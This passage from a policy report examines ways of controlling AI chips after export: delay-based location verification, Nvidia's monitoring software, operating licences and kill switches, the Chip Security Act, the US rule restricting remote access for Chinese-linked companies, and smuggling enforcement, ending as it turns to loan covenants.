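where t is the time for the round trip in milliseconds. If the reply takes 8 milliseconds, the chip is within about 800 km. A radio link through the air can carry a message at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier might allow for 1,200 km.

A reply may be slow even when the chip is nearby, because the cable takes an indirect route, the network is busy, or the owner delays the answer. The chip also needs time to sign. If signing took 5 of the 8 milliseconds, the chip would be no more than 300 km away, but the server could not use this tighter limit, because a faster chip with the same key might have signed in less time.

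How useful this is depends on geography. A server in Kuala Lumpur, about 1,900 km from China's Hainan island, can rule out Hainan if a chip replies within 19 milliseconds over fibre, or within about 12 if the verifier allows for faster radio links. The reply would not show whether the chip was in Malaysia or neighbouring Singapore. A server in Hanoi, roughly 130 km from the Chinese border, would need a reply within about 1.3 milliseconds to rule out China, so it would have to be very close to the chip.

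An owner can make a chip seem farther from the server but not nearer. Mulligan points out that a deliberate delay would widen the range of possible locations, perhaps to the whole globe, which could alert regulators. A smuggler would do better to extract the chip's secret key and put it in another device near the server. James Petrie, a chip security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, told Mulligan that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself and difficult to remove. If each chip has its own key, someone smuggling 5,000 chips would have to extract 5,000 keys.

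Engineers have tried the method on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration that used Google's ordinary cloud servers as landmarks, which suggests that a global system could rent existing machines. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an AI safety lobbying group, also mentions working H100 prototypes and gives an accuracy of about 50 miles, or 80 km. A single server's timing could prove that a chip was within that distance only if the full reply, including the signature, arrived within 0.8 milliseconds. Comparing the usual delays to several servers could give a closer estimate, but an owner could distort it by tampering with the delays.

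The cost looks small. Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, that a global system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Nvidia might spend less than $1 million to roll out the necessary firmware, the basic software built into a chip. In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, another think tank, found that timing signals was the cheapest of the main ways to check a chip's location, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

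A chip's location does not show who is using it or for what. A chip in Kuala Lumpur could pass every location check while a Chinese company used it over the internet to train a model, the practice that the November 2026 rule on remote access targets. The Malaysian police could also be using it to search phone records. In the deterrence condition, location verification raises p, the chance of discovery and a cut-off, only for customers who move chips to a forbidden place.

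### Nvidia's monitoring software

Fleet Intelligence began as an optional service. In December 2025, Nvidia described it as software that customers could install to monitor the health of their chips, and said the chips contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Nvidia made the service generally available for free in May 2026, six months before making it compulsory for foreign neoclouds.

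A small program on each of the customer's servers collects readings such as power use, temperature, errors and how busy the chips are, and sends them to an Nvidia cloud service. Nvidia says the program cannot change anything on the server. The service also uses remote attestation to check each chip's configuration daily or on request. Nvidia supports attestation only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so the service does not offer it for the H100.

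EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service assesses location from server readings and communication delays. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will establish location in government audits or when the new requirement will take effect.

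Nvidia may learn more about how its chips are used from the service than from a simple location check. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier distinguished training from inference using similar readings of power and activity. Nvidia could therefore regain some of the visibility that a cloud provider has into its customers' use, though it would still not know their purposes.

But the customer controls the server the program runs on. Attestation covers the chip's configuration and does not prove that the other readings are true. A customer could also disconnect a chip before selling it. Nvidia would notice that the chip had stopped reporting, but chips also stop reporting for innocent reasons. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. If 1% of them broke down or went offline in a month, someone would have to investigate 1,000 cases to find the few that might be headed to China.

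If Nvidia does find one, it cannot use the software to turn the chip off, as TechSpot notes.

### Licences to operate

An operating licence would let a seller stop a chip without having to reach it. The chip works at full speed only while it holds a signed permission that covers a limited time or amount of computing. When the permission runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the seller or a regulator issues another. An owner who disconnects the chip to avoid the seller's supervision also cuts it off from new permissions.

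A chip can count its own calculations, so its licence can expire after a set number of operations. Unlike the expiring keys for encrypted model weights, such a licence doesn't rely on a clock that the customer can set back. For example, a licence for 10<sup>21</sup> operations lasts about 29 days on a chip with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second running at 40% utilisation.

Petrie proposed a basic version in 2024. He thought a firmware update could add it to existing chips within about a year, and that the H100 already seemed to have the necessary security features. He acknowledged that someone with physical access and expensive equipment could defeat it, though perhaps not reliably on thousands of chips. No major chipmaker is known to sell AI chips that work this way. According to Infobae, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, plans to introduce a bill in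 2027 that would require each advanced processor to have a licence and verify it before connecting.

Licences would raise L, the customer's loss from a cut-off, because the customer could also lose the use of chips it already has. Suppose misuse is worth $50 million to a customer, losing access to new chips would cost it $60 million, and losing its installed chips would cost another $140 million. A seller that can only refuse new orders needs an 83% chance of catching the misuse to deter it. If the seller can also refuse to renew licences, a 25% chance is enough.

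Licences that must be renewed would work particularly well with location checks. The seller could refuse to renew a chip's licence until the chip had answered a check quickly enough to show that it was in an approved area. A smuggled chip would then stop working when its licence ran out, even if nobody had noticed it was missing. A licence would not help the seller discover other misuse, such as surveillance or weapons work.

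As with expiring keys, if permissions lasted only a short time, a brief fault could stop honest customers' work, but longer permissions would give smugglers more time to use stolen chips. Customers would also have to trust the issuer not to withhold permissions in a trade dispute. European governments that worry about an American kill switch in their cloud services would probably worry about one in their chips too.

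### Limiting what a chip will run

A chipmaker could also limit the jobs a chip can run, though making such a limit last is difficult. For example, the chipmaker might restrict how many chips can work closely together, so that a customer could run finished models but not train a very large one.

Nvidia tried a workload limit on a consumer product in 2021. Miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards meant for games, so Nvidia designed some cards to detect mining and run it at about half speed. Within weeks of the first card's release, Nvidia accidentally published a driver that removed its limit. By May 2022, a mining company had released software that restored full speed. The miners were ordinary customers with a financial motive, and a government trying to remove a limit would have far more resources. Ethereum mining was also easy to detect because it involved a distinctive,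 repetitive calculation, whereas permitted and forbidden uses of AI often involve the same calculations.

Petrie and other researchers have proposed a stronger system called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, which has two main parts. A separate "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip can check the data going in and out against a set of rules and block work that breaks the rules. A secure enclosure around both is designed to detect attempts to open it, and can respond by erasing the secret keys or disabling the chip.

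The main advantage is that the rules can change after the sale. A chip might leave the factory with a rule about the size of training runs and later receive one that lets it run only models with approved safeguards. The designers want the system to be open source so buyers can check what it does. It could also require several parties to approve any new rule. A buyer might accept such a system more readily than a switch that only the seller controls.

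FlexHEG could also let customers prove facts about their computations without revealing their data or code. For instance, a customer could show a regulator that a training run had stayed below 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This would answer the complaint that suppliers can enforce rules only by spying on their customers. FlexHEG could also protect a developer's encrypted weights against some of the physical attacks that existing trusted execution environments exclude from their threat models.

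Like the tamper-resistant meter that Ansari discussed, the full version of FlexHEG needs new hardware, which would probably take years to develop and spread. The enclosure would also have to withstand tampering by a well-funded government that has the machine in its own laboratory. FlexHEG can enforce only rules that a processor can check, such as "run only this approved model". It could not enforce "search phone records only with a court order" unless courts issued machine-readable orders.

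### Turning a chip off

With remote disabling, the seller sends a command that stops the chip. Mulligan notes that phone makers already offer this for stolen phones. It is less suited to a data centre, whose owner can block incoming messages or disconnect the machines. To counter this, the chip would have to check in regularly and stop if it got no answer, which would make remote disabling almost the same as an operating licence.

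The seller could also make the chip disable itself when it leaves an approved area, a method known as geofencing. This requires a trustworthy way for the chip to determine its location. Network congestion can also slow a landmark's reply, so a system that turned chips off after every slow reply would sometimes disable the chips of customers who had complied with the restriction.

Remote shutdown and licensing both depend on a secret key that would be dangerous if stolen. A criminal or hostile state that stole the key for signing shutdown commands might be able to stop thousands of customers' chips at once. A stolen licensing key would let a thief keep smuggled chips running, which would be bad for export controls but much less harmful to everyone else.

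### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in Congress in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking exported AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In June, its House sponsor offered a revised version as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill.

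The June text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism would have to reliably show whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to another country the department names. The rules would not apply to chips in the United States.

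The department could accept any of four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- periodic statements by a US-based or otherwise reliable company that keeps secure control of the chips;
- timed signals from a trusted landmark server;
- another method, or a combination, that gives it significant confidence.

It could set different requirements for different regions and companies. The first two options matter for air-gapped data centres, which cannot answer a signal from outside. They also mean the Act might not lead to electronic tracking for some buyers.

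The requirements have weakened as the bill has moved through Congress. The first two columns of dates and duties in the table come from Rehman's comparison, and the last comes from the amendment.

| Requirement | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First security mechanisms | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting suspected diversion or tampering | Required within 180 days | Required within one year | Optional |
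| First study of stronger mechanisms | Due after one year | Due after two years | Due after two years |
| Stronger mechanisms the study supports | Must follow | May follow | May follow |

Stronger mechanisms might therefore not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passes. The Commerce Secretary could also waive any of the Act's requirements, but would first have to find, among other things, that the waived requirements unduly burden US competitiveness and conflict with national security, and give Congress 30 days' notice with detailed figures.

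Supporters and critics disagree about whether the Act opens the way to a kill switch. The Act does not require one, but it does not clearly prohibit one either. It states that nothing in it may be read as directing the Secretary to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The CAIS Action Fund's claim that the Act "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms goes further than this wording.

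Another clause preserves the Secretary's other powers under export law. The later studies must also examine any method the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips, which could include an operating licence. If a future Secretary required a kill switch, a chipmaker would have a good argument that Congress had not authorised it in this Act, but the government might reply that it was relying on the Secretary's other export-law powers. Congress could settle the matter by writing "the Secretary may not require" instead.

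The supporters' account of privacy has a similar problem. The June text lets the department verify chips' ownership and location itself, keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and make companies supply the information for it, whereas the CAIS Action Fund says the location data stays with companies unless they have a diversion to report. Keeping the record is optional, which Rehman considers a flaw because a record would help enforcement and perhaps a future treaty. It would also be very valuable to spies and thieves.

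By early December 2026 the Act was close to becoming law. Eastland reported on 4 December that the leaders of both houses had agreed to attach it and two other chip measures to the final defence bill, and that Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval they needed, had agreed the day before. People familiar with the talks said the three measures had changed very little. Congress had not yet released or voted on the final text, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

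### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia has opposed built-in controls mainly over security and trust. In 2025, after Chinese authorities questioned the safety of its chips, the company said they had no kill switches or backdoors. It argued that adding either would be a bad idea because any hidden way to control a chip gives hackers a way in. It also fears that foreign customers will avoid chips they suspect of serving the US government.

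Supporters of location checks reply that a timed signal cannot read a customer's data or stop its work. The chip only has to sign a number, which recent chips can already do for other purposes. This reply is convincing for location verification but not for operating licences or remote disabling, because a system that can stop a chip on purpose can also stop it by mistake or if someone steals the keys.

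Some critics compare the Act with the Clipper Chip, an encryption device the US government promoted in the 1990s that would have let officials read private messages. The comparison is weak because a landmark server provides a chip's approximate location and no information about the data on it.

Nvidia distinguishes hardware controls from software that the user controls. The CAIS Action Fund quotes it as saying that such software features "are not hardware backdoors". The distinction made sense when Fleet Intelligence was optional. A foreign neocloud still installs the program itself and can inspect the code, but it must now run the program to remain a customer in good standing. For that company, there is little practical difference between a feature of the chip and a condition of buying it.

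The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has also questioned whether tracking would work, calling the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements. In Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he recalls their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

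Nvidia's offer of its software for government audits is better evidence than Foster's memory, because the company would be unlikely to have made the offer if it believed it could not check the location of chips. The offer does not show whether the checks would work against a customer who is trying to cheat.

The commercial objection is harder to assess. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions for export purposes. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, which the US rules did not cover. He fears that the Act and the other chip measures will help Chinese chipmakers in the same way, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

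The satellite story is a fair warning, but the Huawei figures don't support it well. They cover sales inside China, where US export controls already limit what Nvidia can sell, so they are weak evidence of whether buyers in Malaysia or Brazil would reject a chip that reports its location. Huawei would also need enough chips to supply those buyers.

Some foreign buyers may welcome the checks. The June text calls for the Commerce Department to consider looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms, and the reseller in Malaysia was willing to accept monitoring to get quicker approval. Supporters argue that verification would let the United States sell more chips to countries it now considers risky. Buyers who would accept a location check may still hesitate if they expect an operating licence to come next, and Foster has already announced he will propose one.

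## Export rules that apply to chips already installed

A chipmaker's contract binds only the buyer, but US export law applies to the chip itself. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces, cover advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, whoever owns them, so even someone who buys a used H100 in Osaka has to follow them.

Until recently, BIS mainly used these rules to control where chips went and who received them. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. Data centres opened nearby to serve them, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). On 19 November 2026, BIS brought into force a rule that restricts who may use such chips over the internet, even if the chips arrived lawfully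 and have not moved since.

### A limit of about 758 chips

Under the main provision, § 744.24 of the EAR, anyone shipping advanced chips or servers to a data centre needs a US licence if they know that it gives, or will give, certain companies remote access to a large amount of computing power. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. They therefore include the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese retailer but not the Shanghai office of a French bank.

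The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip computing power in US export rules. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

989 × 16 = 15,824

The limit is 12 million and each H100 counts for 15,824, so a data centre could rent up to 758 H100s to restricted companies without a licence. The number is smaller for newer chips, and National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or five of its 72-chip GB200 racks, are enough to exceed the limit. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has now formally rescinded, would have let each customer receive more than twice as much computing power a year without a licence.

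The limit is also far below what a leading AI developer needs. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that Heim and Egan suggested as a trigger for identity checks. The limit can therefore apply to projects below their threshold, such as a system for transcribing intercepted calls, but only if the customer is headquartered in a place the rule covers.

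An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work between buildings. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share work as a single pool. Two linked sites that each rent 500 H100s to a Chinese company together provide 15.8 million TPP. Law firms describe the rule for several small customers differently. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) suggests that BIS counts all the restricted companies' access together, in which case ten Chinese start-ups renting 100 H100s each would exceed the limit. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to computing power for "a" restricted company, which could mean that each company is counted separately. A cautious operator would add up the start-ups' access.

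The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States because their chips were never exported. A Chinese company could still rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia from an American cloud provider without triggering § 744.24, although the provider would need a licence to offer them from Norway.

### What sellers and operators must find out

Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. To show that it lacked knowledge, a chip seller has to collect information about how the data centre checks its own customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

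Under § 744.24, the burden of missing evidence falls on those who want to make the sale. A data centre that hides its records may be unable to buy chips, even though hiding them may help it escape a contract claim.

The seller may also have to check whom its customer's customers serve. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS also counts computing power that goes to an unrestricted customer if that customer trains AI models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. Suppose a Korean developer rents 1,000 H100s in Thailand to train a translation model for a Chinese phone maker. The data centre's customer is Korean, but the computing power is "for" a Chinese company. To find this out, the chip seller would need information about the developer's customers, which many data centres do not ask for today.

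A seller that ships without a licence must also warn the recipient about later changes of use. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the notice must mention the 12 million limit and state that whoever changes the use must get the licence. A recipient who has received this notice cannot easily claim ignorance of the rule.

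Operators that already served restricted companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case. WilmerHale points out that BIS did not identify which prohibition the licence would lift or define the "significant" computing power that requires one, though BIS seems to have meant the same 12 million.

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use, because BIS sees a high risk of smuggling there. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports listing the chips, quantities and companies involved.

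### A new customer for old chips

Suppose a Japanese company buys 2,000 H100s in December 2026 to serve Japanese carmakers. None of the companies has a restricted owner or works for one, so the seller needs no licence and just sends the required notice with the chips. A year later, some of the carmakers leave, and the Japanese company leases 1,000 of the chips to a reseller in Singapore. The reseller rents them to a local subsidiary of a Chinese online retailer, which uses them to train a chatbot.

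The chips are still in the same racks in Japan, but the operator now needs a US licence. BIS treats a change from a permitted to a forbidden use as a "transfer (in-country)", which the EAR regulate. The operator would need the licence even if it had bought the chips second-hand and had no part in importing them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) confirms that access through an intermediary counts, so the reseller's involvement makes no difference. The 90-day period doesn't help the operator because it began serving the retailer after the rule took effect.

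| Party | What it probably knows | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | How many chips it sold, and how the operator checked customers at the time | Refuse new orders and support |
| Operator | The reseller's name, and how many chips it uses and for how long | Demand the user's identity, apply for a licence or close the account |
| Reseller | The retailer's name and perhaps its owner | Tell the operator or end the rental, at the cost of its own income |
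| US government | Very little until someone reports the deal or it demands records | Warn, fine, prosecute or blacklist the companies |

The operator is in the best position to obey the rule, because it can cut off the reseller within minutes. But it may honestly believe that the chips are serving a Singaporean company. Whether it has "knowledge" would then depend on what it ignored. If the reseller refused to name its customer and the operator went ahead, BIS could argue that the operator knew a Chinese user was highly probable. A sensible operator would require resellers to identify their users and those users' owners before giving access.

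The seller might notice the change through Nvidia's monitoring software, which shows how busy chips are, but a new customer in an old data centre could look much like the previous one. If the seller does find out, Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) warns that the seller may have to notify BIS or get authorisation. At a minimum, shipping the operator more chips would be risky.

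### The dispute over legal authority

BIS has not always thought it could regulate rented computing. In January 2009, it advised that providing computing power as a service was not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology. It reaffirmed this in 2014.

When BIS tightened its chip rules in October 2023, it said it was concerned that Chinese companies could undermine the rules by renting computing power, and that it was still considering a regulatory response. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) reasonably takes this to mean that the existing rules did not cover such rentals. BIS then addressed rentals indirectly in the AI Diffusion Rule, by presuming that some cloud services would result in an unlicensed export of the trained model's weights. That approach lapsed in May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

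BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it control remote access to chips through the cloud. The House of Representatives has passed the bill, but the Senate has not. The law firm WilmerHale reports that Congress described the bill as expanding BIS's authority, and the firm questions whether BIS has the power to impose every part of the new rule without the bill. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

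BIS has a good defense for part of the rule in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives it most of its powers. The Act defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. On this reading, BIS is regulating the chip and only incidentally the service. An agency's support for a clearer law also does not prove that it lacks the power already, since it may just want to avoid a lawsuit.

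The argument is strongest for new shipments, because governments commonly refuse to export goods to a buyer that plans to use them in a forbidden way, and renting chips to a Chinese company can be such a use. The argument is weaker for the Japanese operator, whose chips are already installed. A court might agree with BIS that the Chinese retailer has become a new end user, or it might follow the 2009 reasoning that the operator uses the chips and the retailer only buys a service.

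Courts may not settle this question soon. The 2018 Act exempts BIS from most judicial review of its regulations, so the first court test could come when BIS tries to punish an operator. Most operators depend on American chips and would rather comply than fight an enforcement case.

Since November 2023, § 744.23 of the EAR has required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a restricted country. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes BIS guidance from May 2026 confirming that this covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In November, BIS added that the requirement had always applied to exports on behalf of a restricted company that remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It told companies that had broken this requirement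 to report themselves.

Exporters have reason to complain, because a company that read the 2009 advice, the 2014 confirmation and the 2023 remarks could easily have concluded that renting was legal. National Law Review mocks BIS for announcing a prohibition and claiming that it had existed for three years. BIS also said in its May guidance that, "until further notice", honest data centre operators did not have to stop using their installed chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A judge may be reluctant to punish someone for a 2024 deal under a reading that BIS first published in 2026.

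### Nvidia's limit on Chinese customers

Nvidia had begun restricting the same business before the rule came out. On 3 November 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that the company was telling cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. Nvidia gave no written notice, according to *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports*, a Reuters story in The Standard. TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* reports that sales staff had been passing on the condition verbally since the summer, and that it applied worldwide but only to future agreements.

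Yeni Safak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure* notes that Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report when AFP asked. Later in the month, CNBC reported that Nvidia had said it would not sell to customers that rented more than half of their AI chips to Chinese companies. The accounts differ on whether the limit applies to services, revenue or chips. A provider that charges Chinese customers more than others could be under half by chips but over half by revenue.

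Nvidia's limit and § 744.24 restrict different providers. A provider with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and stay within Nvidia's limit, but it would exceed the government's limit of 12 million TPP more than sixfold. A provider with 1,000 H100s could rent 600 to them and stay within the government's limit, but Nvidia would refuse to sell it more. If a single Chinese company used all 600, the provider would also fail the more-than-half test that BIS now finds in the 2023 rule. Nvidia may have chosen its figure with that test in mind.

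Some sellers have since gone further than either limit requires. *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* (Singh) cites CNBC sources who describe sellers telling neoclouds to drop all Chinese customers if they want more chips. The rule still allows a neocloud to rent a few hundred chips to a Chinese company. But a seller that misjudges the number of chips or the customer's ownership could face a large fine, and it loses little by selling scarce chips to someone else.

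Nvidia can refuse an order without going to court or proving anything. The condition is hardest on providers without non-Chinese customers. One provider in Singapore told the *Financial Times* that it was difficult to find enough non-Chinese business outside the United States.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Some Chinese companies have obtained restricted chips without renting them. Earlier in 2026, US prosecutors charged several senior employees of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers into China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026). In October, a report linked 32 restricted B300 chips to the state-owned company China Telecom because someone had left a monitoring tool exposed on the internet, a lapse that investigators cannot count on in other cases.

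TechRadar reports that a rack of B300 chips sold for about $600,000 internationally and $2.8 million in China, so a smuggler could make a profit of up to $2.2 million. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of the transaction. If that value is the Chinese price, the largest fine is $5.6 million, and the chance of being caught has to reach about 39% to deter a smuggler who fears only the fine. If BIS uses the international price, the largest fine is $1.2 million, and a smuggler who was certain to be caught could still make $1 million. Prison sentences and confiscation therefore matter more than fines, at least for smugglers whom the United States can arrest.

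The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, involves both suspected smuggling and remote access. Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling* cites a report by The Information that dates Megaspeed's relationship with the Chinese technology group Alibaba to 2022, when Nvidia introduced Alibaba to the businesswoman who later took control of Megaspeed. Alibaba then rented Nvidia hardware that it could not buy. Washington allowed such deals for years.

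Investigators suspect that chips also went to China. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reports that Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. The Justice Department is running a parallel criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls.

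The government took much longer than Nvidia to act. On 13 November 2026, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, publicly complained that the Commerce Department had still not put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Ten days later, the department listed Megaspeed and six related companies. One of the six was Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary. Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity, according to a source quoted in CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. Alibaba called the listing a mistake and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

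More than two years after the inquiry began, the public still does not know whether Megaspeed broke the law. The delay may be partly because investigators have to trace chips and payments through companies in several countries. Politics probably contributed too. These additions to the Entity List were the first since October 2025, and the administration had held back other listings to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to Outlook India's *US Blacklists Singapore-Based Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Espionage Probe And Alice Huang Ties*.

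Policing § 744.24 could be even harder. Inspectors can find smuggled chips by checking serial numbers, but to find a forbidden customer they have to examine contracts, accounts and ownership records. BIS was already short of money in 2025, and its officers cannot enter a foreign data centre without the owner's consent or the local government's help. The rule therefore makes sellers and operators collect the evidence. This works well with companies that fear losing access to American chips, but badly with any willing to forge their customer lists.

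### Sanctions on an operator that already has the chips

An operator on the Entity List can no longer receive American goods, software or technology without a licence, which BIS usually refuses. The operator may also lose spare parts, software updates and intellectual property licences, according to Outlook India, but the listing does not switch off the chips it already has. Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed 17 months before Megaspeed was listed, so the company's main new losses were probably access to other American suppliers and the trust of banks and customers.

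BIS can also act against people who help the operator. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to finance, service or use an item they know has been involved in an export violation. BIS has applied this rule to aircraft, and in September 2025 it removed eight planes belonging to the Belarusian airline Belavia from a list that had prevented their maintenance (BIS, *News and Updates*, 2026). Chips need much less maintenance than aircraft, so the threat of action against its lenders and customers may hurt a cloud company more than the loss of repairs.

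Fines are effective against companies with something to lose in the United States. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip factory equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay $252 million, the legal maximum, for illegal shipments to China worth $126 million. The settlement came about four years after the last shipment. The German company Bosch, which reported its own violations, agreed to a penalty of half the value of its shipments. A small Malaysian operator with no American assets could ignore a fine, and only Malaysian authorities could seize its servers.

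The US government can also pressure those authorities. Legal 500 reports that BIS is pursuing import restrictions and less favourable export treatment for countries that evade the rule. These measures could persuade a government to inspect its data centres, but they would also punish businesses that had nothing to do with the violation.

Suppose an operator would make $50 million by secretly serving a Chinese company, and a listing would cost it $100 million in lost contracts and lost access to new chips. To deter the operator, BIS would need a more than 50% chance of discovering the deal and acting on it. If the operator planned to close in two years, when its chips would be outdated, a listing might cost it only $30 million, and it would not be deterred even if it were certain to be listed.

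### Who uses the chips and what they do with them

BIS justifies the rule by citing dangerous uses. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists faster development of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and changes in the military balance. But § 744.24 mostly restricts who can use the chips, and it treats alike very different projects by the same user. A Chinese hospital group that wants 1,000 H100s to look for tumours needs its data centre to get a licence. A Thai police force that uses the same chips to search phone records without a court order does not trigger the requirement, and neither does a Chinese company that plans a cyberattack with 700 of them.

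Purpose matters mainly in the exception for commercial recommender systems. An operator may exceed the limit without a licence if the restricted company uses the computing only to rank, filter or suggest products or content, and someone files a report with BIS. A Chinese shopping app could rent 2,000 H100s to choose which products to show its customers. It would lose the exception if it also used them to write product descriptions, because the exception excludes systems that generate new content.

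The operator will struggle to check this, because it cannot see what a model is for. A customer could run its recommendation system during the day and train a chatbot at night. The required report still gives the government some basis for enforcement, because a false statement to BIS is itself an offence.

BIS can also attach conditions to individual licences. In January 2026, it began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case. The conditions in the Federal Register exclude prohibited military uses and require the Chinese buyer to screen its own customers for unauthorised remote access. A licence for rented chips could similarly forbid military work and require the operator to keep records. Enforcing it would involve the same difficulty as enforcing an acceptable use policy, but the government could penalise violations.

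The January policy also fits awkwardly with the new rule, because an operator can cut off a Chinese company that rents an H200 but not a company that owns one. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the third quarter of 2026 before it stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Allowing rentals under close supervision would therefore preserve more leverage than allowing sales. Blocking both keeps more computing power from Chinese companies in the short run, which is BIS's main aim, but it also gives them a stronger reason to switch to Chinese chips. Alibaba already expects its own processors to reduce the new rule's long-term effect.

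## How lenders lose leverage once a loan is paid out

AI data centres cost billions of dollars, and their owners borrow much of the money. A lender could therefore write a usage restriction into a loan, for example by forbidding the borrower to rent chips to anyone who tracks people without a court order. Whether the borrower would obey depends largely on how much of the money it has already received. A chipmaker can refuse to sell a customer more chips, and few other companies make chips as good. A bank's refusal to lend again would matter less, because the borrower could more easily find another bank.

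### From negotiation to prepayment

Large projects such as pipelines and data centres often borrow through a new company that owns the project and little else. The lenders usually pay out the loan in instalments, called disbursements, as the work proceeds. In return, the borrower makes promises, or covenants, that last until it has repaid the loan. Breaking a covenant can count as a default, and the lenders may then demand immediate repayment of the whole loan, called acceleration. A borrower can escape its covenants by repaying early, or prepaying, if it can find the money.

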